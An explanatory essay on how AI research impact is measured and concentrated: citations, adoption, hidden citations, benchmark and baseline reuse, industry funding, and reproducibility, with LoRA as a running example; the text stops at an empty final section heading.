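# How research impact decides which AI methods and models are built upon, and whether it favours safety

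## What counts as research impact for an AI method or model?

Research impact is the effect of research on later research. In artificial intelligence (AI), it can be seen in citations, attempts to repeat experiments, and the use of published code, datasets and trained models. Researchers look at this evidence when they choose what to build on, because they have time to test only a few of the methods that appear each year. Institutions also use citation counts to evaluate papers and their authors. Safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm, gains users in the same way as other AI research.

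Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a method that made the whole journey from paper to common use. Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as a cheap way to fine-tune a large language model, that is, to train an existing model further for a particular task. Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and modern models have billions of them. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a task requires is much simpler than the model itself. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, set out the mechanics. A layer of the model multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. LoRA leaves $W$ frozen and adds two thin matrices, $B$ (of size $m \times r$) and $A$ (of size $r \times n$), where $r$ is far smaller than $m$ or $n$. The layer's output becomes

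$$h = Wx + \gamma BAx,$$

with $\gamma$ as a scaling factor. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, and $B$ starts at zero, so the modified model begins exactly where the original stood. For a layer with 4,096 rows and columns and $r = 8$, that means 65,536 trainable numbers in place of about 16.8 million, or 0.4%. After training, an engineer can add the product $BA$ into $W$, and the finished model runs as fast as the original did.

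LoRA is compact, which makes it easy to package. The company Hugging Face maintains a library called PEFT (for "parameter-efficient fine-tuning"), and *PEFT (Hugging Face)*, a teaching page from the college VIPS, credits the library with turning LoRA into a one-line import. It also describes PEFT as the foundation of TRL, Axolotl and Unsloth, three other packages for training models. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* says such methods use less memory, but does not guarantee that they match the performance of full fine-tuning. Users evidently accepted this trade-off, since Lee and colleagues call LoRA the de facto standard.

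LoRA also became a baseline, an existing method against which researchers compare new ones, usually on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). PiSSA's inventors, who changed the starting values of LoRA's two matrices, reported an accuracy gain of around 10% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Lee and colleagues collected 64 studies of such variants and found that 46 gave results at one fixed learning rate (the size of the steps a model takes in training). They then compared nine variants with plain LoRA, tuning the settings for each. With a suitable learning rate, all the methods peaked within 1–2% of one another. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) similarly reports that several variants lead at small learning rates, but that the lead shrinks as plain LoRA approaches its best performance.

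People use "impact" to mean attention, confirmation, adoption and intellectual influence, and LoRA has all four. It has attention because other authors cite it, and confirmation because teams other than the original one have rerun it and found it competitive. Its adoption includes PEFT and the training runs of people who may never have opened the paper. Its intellectual influence shows in the dozens of researchers who took the low-rank idea as the starting point for their own methods. A method can have some kinds of impact without the others. PiSSA has citations and a reported gain, but on Lee and colleagues' evidence the gain disappears under fair tuning.

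Confirmation is the most expensive of these to establish and the hardest to count, because someone has to pay to repeat the experiment and the outcome appears in a separate paper, with no running total attached to the original. A reproduction (a different team obtaining the same or similar results) also covers only what the second team tried. Lee and colleagues worked with four models of between 0.6 and 13 billion parameters, which leaves open whether the result holds for larger models. Confirmation also doesn't mean that anyone uses the result.

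### What authors use citations for

Citations are the standard measure of attention because databases can count them easily, but they don't reliably measure anything more. A paper that builds on LoRA, one that claims to beat it and one that lists it among a dozen other fine-tuning methods each add one to LoRA's citation count.

*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies citations by the role of the citing sentence, using 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. A supporting citation points to evidence, methods or findings in line with the citing author's approach. A contrasting citation points to a competing approach, a contradictory finding or a baseline that the citing author improves upon. Everything else, such as background and definitions, counts as a mention. In these papers, 21% of citations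 were supporting, 19% were contrasting and 60% were mentions.

A contrasting citation may reflect a work's standing, because researchers often choose baselines that readers expect to see. In Liu and colleagues' sample, however, works cited for contrast were newer and had fewer citations on average (322) than works that were only mentioned (670). Heavily cited work thus tends to be cited as background, which gives the least evidence of whether anyone used it. The citation labels are approximate. A language model assigned them from the citing sentence and its neighbours, and its agreement with the majority of three human annotators was moderate (0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

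Earlier studies using other categories found much the same, and *Measuring academic influence* (Zhu, Turney and colleagues, 2015) reviews several of them. In 1975, Moravcsik and Murugesan judged 40% of the references in a sample of physics papers to be perfunctory. In 2006, Teufel and colleagues could assign no specific function to 62.7% of references and found that 18.9% supplied something essential, such as a definition, a tool or a starting point. Simkin and Roychowdhury traced the spread of misprints from one reference list to the next and estimated that authors read only about a fifth of what they cite. More than 300 papers copied a reference to a nonexistent paper by the computer scientist Gerard Salton, which somebody had created by accidentally merging two real references.

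In a study by Zhu and colleagues, 40 researchers, three quarters of them computer scientists, marked the references that had inspired the core ideas in 100 of their own papers. They marked 322 of 3,143 references (10.3%), or about three per paper. But the participants were volunteers, and the form told them at the outset that most papers rest on one to four essential references, which may well have steered them towards three.

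Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out the marked references and gave it a score from 0 to 1 that combined the share of its picks that were correct with the share of marked references it found. Random picks scored 0.10. A classifier using only each reference's citation count in the wider literature scored 0.12, while one using only the number of times the citing paper mentioned the reference in its text scored 0.35. The best combination of four clues scored 0.42. A large citation count is therefore almost no help in judging whether a particular author relied on a work, but repeated mentions help a fair amount. Zhu and colleagues suggest counting a citation only if the citing paper mentions the work more than once. This would be an improvement but still a rough measure, since more than half of the references their best classifier picked were wrong.

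### Counting use instead of mention

Adoption means that later work uses a method, model, dataset or benchmark. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, tried to measure it for foundation models, which are large pretrained models that others can reuse for many tasks. They took 1,629 such models and 522,248 papers that cite them, from every field of science, and extracted about 1.4 million citations, each with three sentences of context. They then used a language model to sort the citations into three classes: background, where the author only discusses the model; usage, where the author ran the model unchanged; and customization, where the author trained it further or otherwise modified it. They count usage and customization as adoption.

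Trišović and colleagues find that citation counts overstate adoption by 160% over five years. If 100 papers adopt a model, a citation count would give 260. The size of the gap depends on the classifier, and they report that an uncorrected language model would have overstated adoption by 22% and customization by 124%. They checked its output and adjusted their estimates.

This method misses some uses of a model. A company engineer who fine-tunes a model and publishes nothing leaves no citation to classify, and neither does a researcher who uses a model without citing it. A researcher who runs a model but cites it only once, in the introduction, appears to cite it only as background. Finding such cases requires looking at code, downloads and records of which models were derived from which, all of which have gaps of their own.

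Trišović and colleagues found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, made up 78% of adoptions since 2019. Scientists customised the model in 40% of their adoptions of open models, compared with 18% for closed ones. The data stop in 2024, and use of closed models was growing much faster by then, so the share of open models could be lower now.

### Hidden citations

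The opposite error happens when a method becomes so familiar that authors name it without citing its source. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation" in 1968. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2024) calls each such case a hidden citation and presents a way to find them in bulk.

Meng and colleagues began with the sentences in which authors cite well-known papers. They applied a topic model, a statistical method that groups phrases and documents that tend to occur together. A phrase counted as a catchphrase if it pointed to a single topic with a probability of at least 95%, and a paper counted as foundational if it drew at least 5% of the references within the topic. Whenever a later paper contained the catchphrase but cited none of the foundational papers, they recorded a hidden citation. Two physics specialists checked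 20 of the topics by hand, and in about nine cases out of ten the algorithm had found the paper they would have chosen.

In physics, foundational papers collected on average 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one. Meng and colleagues write in their abstract that hidden citations outnumber explicit ones for influential discoveries, which is true of some papers but not of the average. The 1981 paper on cosmological inflation, for example, had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as explicit ones. They call the figures for individual papers provisional because they had to divide each topic's total among several sources.

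The more often papers mentioned a topic, the less likely a given paper was to cite the source (a correlation of −0.61), whereas the number of citations the topic already had made almost no difference (0.02). The chance of a citation also fell by roughly 20% in the 20 years after publication. Around 60% of hidden citations still credited the source indirectly, by citing another work that cites the original, often a review or a textbook.

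Meng and colleagues ran the same analysis on computer science and found 206 topics with hidden citations, including deep reinforcement learning and generative adversarial networks. They describe the patterns as largely indistinguishable from those in physics. Their corpus ends in January 2019, before LoRA and most of today's language models existed, so the 0.98 can't be assumed to hold for current AI research. A method collects hidden citations only if it has a name that experts link to one source. LoRA meets this condition, so it still looks like a natural candidate.

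Citation counts therefore overstate adoption and understate influence. They include papers that cite a method only in a background list, and they miss papers that use an idea without citing it, which happens most with the ideas the field has absorbed most completely. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

### Epoch AI's notable models

Some organisations have had to turn impact into a written rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the development of AI, keeps a database of more than 3,500 models and marks some of them as notable. According to its documentation, in the version of June 2026, a trained model is notable if it meets any one of these tests:

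- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance, typically on a recognised benchmark
- an equivalent level of historical significance
- notability at least as great as the above, in the judgement of Epoch's staff

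Epoch AI's pages disagree on how many citations make a model notable. The *Epoch Database Guide*, the documentation in force in early 2024, set the threshold at 1,000, and Epoch's data page still gave that figure in July 2026. The most likely explanation is that Epoch raised the threshold and did not update the data page. Until the two pages agree, a model with 3,000 citations and no other claim to notability is notable on one and not on the other, so anyone quoting a number of "notable models" needs to know which rule produced it. Citation counts also depend on their source, and Epoch switched from Google Scholar to Semantic Scholar after Google Scholar stopped permitting automated queries.

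Citations also count indirectly, through benchmarks. A benchmark is "recognised" if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or an associated publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. A rarely cited model can therefore become notable by leading on a benchmark that qualified with 100 citations, although the model would need 5,000 to qualify through its own citations. Citations in the papers behind later notable models also count as evidence of a model's historical significance. The list is still not a citation ranking, since a model can qualify on cost or users alone. Epoch also accepted the weather model GraphCast as state of the art based on comparisons that used no standard benchmark.

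Epoch's examples show which models it counts as notable. It includes the system from DeepMind's *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, which learned to play video games, because the paper has more than 5,000 citations and advanced the state of the art. It also includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, a learning machine that Marvin Minsky helped to build in the early 1950s, although no paper was dedicated to it. Epoch excludes Minsky's theoretical thesis on such machines, despite its historical significance, because it has no trained model. *Scaling scaling laws with board games* is also excluded, because it used small models, attracted fewer citations and did not aim to set a record. It examined how performance changes with scale, and results of this kind can shape later research even if nobody runs the models again. A list of notable models will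 therefore miss some influential ideas.

Epoch's rule also affected a study by Trišović and colleagues that was designed to look beyond citations. They started from Epoch's collection when compiling their foundation models, so citations partly determined which models the study could include.

### scikit-learn's rule for new algorithms

The maintainers of scikit-learn, a free Python library of standard machine-learning methods, use impact to decide which methods to include. According to scikit-learn's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they consider only well-established algorithms. Their rule of thumb is at least three years since publication, at least 200 citations, and wide use and usefulness. They make an exception for a technique that clearly improves a widely used method, for instance by making it faster.

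An algorithm that meets the thresholds must also fit the library's common interface. Its proposer should provide research papers or implementations in similar packages, show typical applications, and support any claimed improvement with benchmarks or plots. The maintainers also expect it to outperform the library's existing methods in at least some areas. Deep learning and reinforcement learning are out of scope, so LoRA could not be added however many citations it had.

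The maintainers say they set these thresholds because every algorithm needs years of upkeep, often by volunteers, and its inventor may lose interest in that time. An older version of scikit-learn's page has the same thresholds but is blunter. Its answer to whether a contributor can add a newly published algorithm begins with "No". If anything, the maintainers have since become stricter. In September 2023 Gaël Varoquaux, one of the library's developers, quoted the rule to a would-be contributor and added that the bar had become "even harder", because the team was putting documentation and better support for data tables ahead of new algorithms.

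This filter is more demanding than a citation count because it combines attention with adoption and adds a delay in which other people can discover faults. But neither this list nor Epoch's includes independent reproduction, so a paper can meet the criteria on both without any outside team having repeated its main experiment.

Requiring wide use before admission is also somewhat circular, because admission to a popular library is one of the ways a method comes into wide use. This is a small instance of cumulative advantage, in which work that people already cite or use attracts more citations and use as a result. Anyone can still publish a compatible implementation elsewhere, and the maintainers offer to list it among the library's related projects. New methods get into PEFT much faster. It already includes GraLoRA and RandLoRA, two of the variants in which Lee and colleagues found no systematic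 advantage over plain LoRA.

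## Why do citations concentrate on a few papers, benchmarks and baselines?

Ordinary citation is circular in the same way as scikit-learn's rule for new algorithms. Researchers find papers through the reference lists of other papers, so they are more likely to find, and then cite, a paper that already has many citations. In 1968 Robert Merton described a similar process in how scientists receive credit. When a famous scientist and an unknown one do comparable work, the famous one gets most of the recognition. He called this the Matthew effect, after a Gospel verse in which those who already have receive more. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price described the process mathematically and called it cumulative advantage.

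Under Price's rule, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation grows with the citations it already has. If paper $i$ has $k_i$ citations, then

$$P(\text{next citation goes to } i) = \frac{k_i + 1}{\sum_j (k_j + 1)},$$

where the sum runs over all papers. The added 1 gives uncited papers a chance of a first citation. A paper with 99 citations is therefore 100 times as likely as an uncited paper to receive the next one.

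The rule leads to extreme inequality even if every paper is equally good. Suppose each new paper cites 30 earlier ones, so the average paper has 30 citations and a weight of 31 in the rule. Let $u$ be the share of papers with no citations. Each reference goes to an uncited paper with probability $u/31$, so a new paper removes $30u/31$ papers from the uncited group on average and adds itself. The share is stable when $u = 1 - 30u/31$, which gives $u = 31/61$. About 51% of papers then have no citations, even though the mean is 30 and papers differ only in age and luck.

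### Two equally good methods

Mathematicians study this kind of process with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time. The balls can stand for users of two equally good methods, A and B, which start with one user each. Every newcomer picks an earlier user at random and copies that person's choice.

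The first newcomer chooses A with probability 1/2. If that happens, A has two of the three users, and the second newcomer chooses A with probability 2/3. The chance that A gets both newcomers is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. B has the same chance of getting both, which leaves 1/3 for an even split. Every possible split remains equally likely as more newcomers arrive, so after 98 of them, A is as likely to have 1 of the 100 users as 50 or 99.

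As the number of users grows, A's final share becomes equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. It has a 20% chance of ending above 80% and a 20% chance of ending below 20%, so there is a 40% chance that one of the methods ends up with over 80% of the users. If the 98 newcomers had each chosen by coin toss instead of copying, the chance of such a lopsided result would be less than one in a billion.

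An early lead changes the odds a great deal. If A starts with three users and B with one, the probability that A's final share is below $x$ is $x^3$, so A ends below half only 12.5% of the time, even though it is no better than B. The same proportional lead is much safer once more people have chosen. If A starts with 30 users and B with 10, A ends below half about once in 1,900 cases. The first few choices therefore matter far more than later ones, and people make them when they know least about either method.

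Many researchers choose their comparisons more or less by copying, though they do sometimes test the options first, which the urn model leaves out. *AgentExpt* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers typically start from a few closely related papers and look up which baselines and datasets those papers used. This is an observation about daily practice, and the paper does not measure how common it is.

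### Datasets and baselines

The most detailed evidence of concentration in AI concerns benchmark datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied how researchers used them between 2015 and 2020. Their data came from Papers With Code, a catalogue of papers, datasets and results that volunteers and Facebook AI Research maintained. They sorted the papers into 133 tasks, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task. Economists use this number to measure inequality of income. Here it is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. With $n$ datasets, $x_i$ uses of dataset $i$ and a mean of $\bar{x}$ uses,

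$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

Koch and colleagues multiplied the Gini coefficient by $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that coefficient if they were used 57, 20, 13, 6 and 4 times. After allowing for the size and age of the tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 in five years, and more slowly in natural language processing.

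Researchers had other datasets to choose from. In the median task, 62.5% of the distinct datasets in use had been made for that task, yet papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks 57.8% of the time. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers evaluated models on a dataset made for image generation. The datasets' origins were even more concentrated than their use. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses that Koch and colleagues could trace to an institution.

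*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used the same catalogue and found a similar imbalance. The top 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and in computer vision the top 5% appeared in as many as the other 95%. Many benchmarks saw little repeated use. Of the 3,765 with at least one result, only 51% had results from three or more different dates.

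Ott and colleagues also looked separately at datasets with first results in 2018, which all had about the same time to attract users. In this group, the top 22% of language datasets and the top 21% of vision datasets each matched the rest of their field combined. Some of the overall inequality therefore comes from age, because older datasets have had longer to accumulate papers. But a large gap had opened within about four years even between datasets of the same age.

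Both studies cover a period that ended by 2022, and they share a source, so they aren't independent. Newer evidence is narrower. *LAND* (2026) examines datasets for neuromorphic computing, which imitates how nerve cells signal, and reports that most papers introducing such a dataset cite only one other. This has been true for ten years and may have become more common since 2022.

Li and colleagues built the largest collection of baselines from 108,825 papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2015 and 2025. Their software located the experiment sections, and a language model helped decide which of the works cited there were baselines. They found 116,970 baselines and 543,205 links between a paper and a baseline, or about five baselines per paper. The reuse rate, which is the share of baselines in a given year that dated from an earlier year, has stayed above 70% in recent years and sometimes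 exceeded 85%.

Li and colleagues take the high reuse rate as a sign that the field relies on a core set of established methods, but the rate can't show concentration. It would be just as high if every paper picked different baselines, provided they were all at least a year old. Some reuse is also unavoidable, since a method has to exist before anyone can compare against it. The average baseline has fewer than five recorded uses in ten years, which could mean that a few baselines are extremely popular and most are neglected, or that use is spread fairly evenly. A Gini coefficient calculated from the 543,205 links would show how concentrated use is. Li and colleagues collected the links to train a system that recommends baselines and datasets according to past use, and such tools could themselves add to cumulative advantage.

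### Papers funded by technology companies

A funder's resources and reputation can also give a paper an early lead. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, compared 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences according to the funders named in their acknowledgements. Industry funded about 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
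|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None stated | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The typical industry-funded paper had about twice as many citations as one with other funding, and more than eight times as many as one with no stated funder. In every group, the mean is far above the median, so a few papers account for much of each group's total.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4% and 2% in the other groups. This comparison is misleading, and the medians are better evidence. The percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number $h$ for which $h$ papers have at least $h$ citations each. It grows more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing by that number favours the smallest group. The threshold for high impact also differs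 by group, at 570 citations for industry-funded papers and 893 for papers with public or non-profit funding.

But Gnewuch and Ruas don't show that company money causes citations. Companies may choose to fund strong teams and popular topics, and they did not compare papers on the same topic by similar teams. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest other reasons too. Companies release software and datasets that many people cite, such as Meta's PyTorch library, and recruit researchers who already have wide networks. Across all the papers, the correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

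Their figures give little support to the "greater insularity" that their title also attributes to industry-funded papers. These papers cited other industry-funded work only 2 percentage points more often than papers in general did, and papers in the other two groups favoured work from their own group more strongly. Most of any citation advantage that industry-funded papers have must therefore come from papers without industry funding.

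### How far back authors cite

Authors prefer to cite recent work, which limits how long an early lead lasts. Under Price's rule alone, the oldest papers would stay on top indefinitely. Gnewuch and Ruas found that citations to a paper peaked two years after publication and then fell steeply. The average work cited by an industry-funded paper was 4.79 years old, compared with 4.92 years for papers with other funding and just over 5 years for unfunded papers. The gap between industry-funded and other funded papers is therefore tiny, at under seven weeks.

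Differences between research topics are much larger. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compared research on reward models with research on evaluation metrics. Both score a language model's outputs, but reward models do so during training, while metrics do so to measure the model's quality. Reward models are a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Gehrmann used a keyword search to collect up to 300 papers per year on each topic. For papers published in 2025, the average cited work was 3.6 years old in the reward-model group and 5.0 years old in the metrics group. In reward-model papers, 62.2% of citations went to work less than two years old.

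In a field whose output doubles every year, three quarters of all papers are less than two years old, so even an author who picked references at random would cite mostly new ones. Citing mostly recent papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean neglecting older work. Reward-model research has grown very fast, which probably explains part of the difference.

But Gehrmann also found a case in which researchers overlooked a useful baseline. For a reward-model benchmark, they had asked models which of two translations human raters preferred. They concluded that the harder examples called for more sophisticated mechanisms, but they hadn't tried any of the metrics that translation researchers already used. Gehrmann ran one from 2022 called CometKiwi, which has only 550 million parameters. On the hard translations from English into Chinese, it chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 80% for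 the much larger GPT-4o. From English into German it scored 68%, one point behind the best model. It did clearly worse on translations into English, scoring 59%, while GPT-4o scored 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. CometKiwi was therefore not a general replacement, but the benchmark should have included it as a baseline.

The episode fits Gehrmann's wider finding that fewer than 10% of the citations in either field went to the other. Citing recent work therefore weakens cumulative advantage over time but does not spread attention more widely, because authors replace old favourites with new ones from the same field.

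### What heavily cited papers value

The text of heavily cited papers gives some idea of what their authors expected readers to reward. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every sentence that presented an attribute of the research as desirable. They started with a list of ethical principles from earlier literature, added values they found while reading ten papers together, and then annotated the full set, adding further values by consensus. This produced more than 3,500 annotated sentences and 59 values.

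Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Several of these encourage citations to concentrate. To show better performance, an author needs a benchmark that readers recognise and a baseline they respect, and both are likely to be popular already.

Social purposes were much rarer. Birhane and colleagues found that 68% of the papers mentioned no societal need and only 4% rigorously explained how the work would serve one. Two of the 100 papers mentioned possible negative effects, and only one discussed them. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

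The ranking of values is more reliable than the exact percentages. Two annotators independently marked 40% of the papers. They agreed on 87% of sentence-level decisions, but their agreement on which values a paper contained was only moderate after correcting for chance (0.45, where 1 is perfect). They agreed more closely on which values were most common.

A bigger limitation is that Birhane and colleagues read no lightly cited papers. If 96% of those also emphasise performance, then that emphasis is common throughout machine learning and cannot explain why some papers attract more citations. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) sets out a shorter list of ten values, including performance, openness, fairness and societal implications, which a computer could look for in a much larger collection. This would make it practical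 to compare highly and lightly cited papers. But Birhane and colleagues warn that the automatic methods they tried missed subtler expressions of a value and favoured obvious ones.

### Merit, comparability or an early lead?

Popular papers may instead be popular because they are good. Suppose paper A gets 30 citations a year on its merits and paper B gets 10. After one year A has three times as many citations as B, and in the second year it again receives three times as many. Price's rule predicts almost the same pattern. A correlation between past and future citations is therefore weak evidence for cumulative advantage.

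Copying can also favour the better method. If newcomers in the urn example give each user of the better method twice the weight, that method's share eventually approaches 100%, even from a poor start. This may take a long time, and newcomers have to be able to tell which method is better. The LoRA variants whose published gains faded under fair tuning suggest that newcomers often can't.

Citations also concentrate on a few benchmarks because researchers need comparable results. If every laboratory tested its models on its own data, nobody could tell whose model was better. Koch and colleagues accept this argument and add that large datasets are expensive, and that some require data that few institutions can obtain, such as medical records. They also propose, but did not test, a Matthew effect among benchmarks and the institutions behind them.

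The need for comparable results seems to me the best explanation of why researchers on a task settle on a few datasets. It is a much weaker explanation of which datasets they choose, since any dataset would do if everybody used it. It also doesn't require image-generation researchers to adopt datasets from other tasks, although a large collection of photographs may suit them perfectly well. Language researchers need comparable results as much as anyone, yet their use of datasets concentrated more slowly. Koch and colleagues suggest that text datasets may be easier to make. If so, the difficulty of making a dataset also affects how concentrated its field becomes.

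A measure of quality that doesn't depend on popularity, such as Lee and colleagues' comparison of LoRA variants, could help separate these explanations. Accuracy would be unlikely to explain large differences in adoption among those variants, though ease of use or a better fit with available hardware might. The same approach would work for open models, given independent test results and dated records of their use.

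Another test would be to compare communities that have similar needs but little contact. If popularity depends on merit, they should settle on the same dataset or method. If it depends on early luck, they should often settle on different ones, as repeated runs of the urn do. The 133 tasks in Koch and colleagues' data come close to this, except that the researchers working on them read one another's papers and borrow one another's datasets.

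The clearest test of cumulative advantage would be to change papers' visibility regardless of their quality. For example, a conference could randomise the order in which its website lists accepted papers, then track their citations for several years. Papers near the top would presumably gain some extra citations at first. If later citations depended only on merit, this lead would stop growing once people stopped using the list. Under cumulative advantage, it would keep growing, because the extra citations would bring in readers who had never seen the list.

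## Is AI research that can be reproduced more likely to be built on?

Reproduction tests a paper's quality in a way that doesn't depend directly on its popularity. If merit decides what researchers build on, papers whose results other teams can reproduce should be cited and used more than papers whose results they can't. The evidence from machine learning suggests that they are. But most of it comes from one researcher's attempts to reproduce 255 papers, and it doesn't show that reproducibility causes the extra citations.

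Researchers can reproduce an AI paper by rerunning the original code on the original data, or by reimplementing the method, which means writing new code from the description in the paper. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) calls rerunning "reproducibility" and reimplementation "replicability", though other researchers use the two words interchangeably. A successful rerun shows that the code gives the published numbers, while reimplementation tests whether the method as described gives them, so it can expose an error in the code or a missing step in the paper. Reimplementation also takes far more work, which is probably why, as Raff and colleagues observe, few researchers have studied it.

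### The dispute over failed replications

The best-known claim about reproducibility and citations comes from the social sciences. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 studies that other researchers had repeated in three large projects: 41 from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. A study counted as replicated if the repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

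By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. Only 12% of later papers that cited the failed studies acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggested that reviewers may hold interesting findings to a lower standard, but they had no data on rejected papers and did not claim to have shown a cause.

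The machine-learning researcher Edward Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data and disagreed with them. He first objected to their use of a Poisson model, a common choice for counts, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. The mean in the data was 438 citations, so the model implies a standard deviation of about 21, with nearly every paper having between 375 and 500 citations. The actual variance was 504,639, which gives a standard deviation of about 710. When a model assumes far less variation than the data contain, chance differences between papers can look like a real effect.

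The Poisson model fits the data poorly, but this doesn't refute the original result, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which estimate uncertainty from the scatter in the data instead of the Poisson formula. These can still be unreliable with only 80 papers and a few very high citation counts, but they remove the most obvious problem.

Raff then ran six simple regressions. He fitted two models, the Poisson and the negative binomial (which allows a larger variance), to each of three datasets: citations from Google Scholar, citations from Semantic Scholar, and the Semantic Scholar citations with medical papers added. Papers that failed to replicate did not have more citations in any of the six regressions. He found no significant relation in the Google Scholar data, but replicated papers had significantly more citations in the Semantic Scholar data. One negative binomial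 estimate implies that replicated papers had 86 times as many citations, which is implausible because the Poisson model implies only 12% more on the same data. The two models agree almost exactly on the other datasets, so the larger estimate is probably a misprint or a failed fit.

The regressions also used a different sample. Raff found 139 papers in the data and could not work out how the original analysis had arrived at 80. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy explain that they kept only studies on which experts had placed bets in a prediction market before the studies were repeated. Their sample therefore included every study from economics and from *Nature* and *Science*, but only 41 of the 100 in psychology. Adding the other 59 gives 139. Psychology made up 72% of Raff's sample, compared with 51% of the original one. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had already reported no significant gap within psychology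 alone, but they also say that their overall result holds when they add the remaining psychology studies.

The results also differ because the six regressions pooled papers from all the fields, whereas Serra-Garcia and Gneezy gave each project its own average. Papers in *Nature* and *Science* receive about 40 citations a year, compared with three to six for papers in the psychology journals, and they also replicated more often (62% against 39%). Pooling can therefore make replicated papers look more cited even if they aren't cited more within any field.

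### A model of citations over time

Raff recognised the pooling problem, and his main contribution is a model that avoids it. It predicts each paper's citations year by year for up to ten years. Let $r_i$ be 1 if paper $i$ replicated and 0 if it failed, and let $f$ be its field. Leaving out some technical details, the expected number of citations in year $t$ is

$$\mu_{i,t} = e^{\,b_f + \beta_f r_i} \cdot g^{\max(t-s,\,0)}.$$

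Here $b_f$ sets the field's usual citation rate and $\beta_f$ is the quantity of interest. If $\beta_f$ is zero, replication makes no difference, and if it is 0.7, replicated papers get about twice as many citations per year. The last factor describes how the rate changes as a paper ages. With $g = 1.1$ and $s = 2$, for example, the rate stays level for two years and then grows by 10% a year. The model draws pairs of $g$ and $s$ from a shared pool, so it can also show whether citations to replicated papers follow a different pattern over time.

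Actual counts vary around $\mu$ with a variance of $\mu + \mu^2/\varphi$, so a small $\varphi$ allows for a lot of scatter. For example, a mean of 438 and a $\varphi$ of 0.38 give roughly the variance that the Poisson model could not accommodate. The model also accounts separately for years in which a paper has no citations.

Raff found no relation between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science, whichever citation source he used. In medicine, replicated papers had higher citation rates. The model explained 41% of the variation with Google Scholar data and 24% with Semantic Scholar data including medicine. The best simple negative binomial regression explained less than 1%.

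The samples from economics and from *Nature* and *Science* are so small that the model could easily fail to detect a moderate gap in either direction. Raff's analysis therefore shows that the 2021 finding depends on the choice of model and sample, but it doesn't show that these fields reward reliable work. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) likewise reports that citations don't predict replicability in psychology.

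Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in citations after a failed replication became public, but they had only a few years of data. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that, over a 14-year period after publication, citations fell by an average of 14% following news of the failure, and that the decline grew with time. The papers still kept most of their citations. Because the study compared citations before and after the news, its result is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison between different papers would be.

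### 255 machine-learning papers

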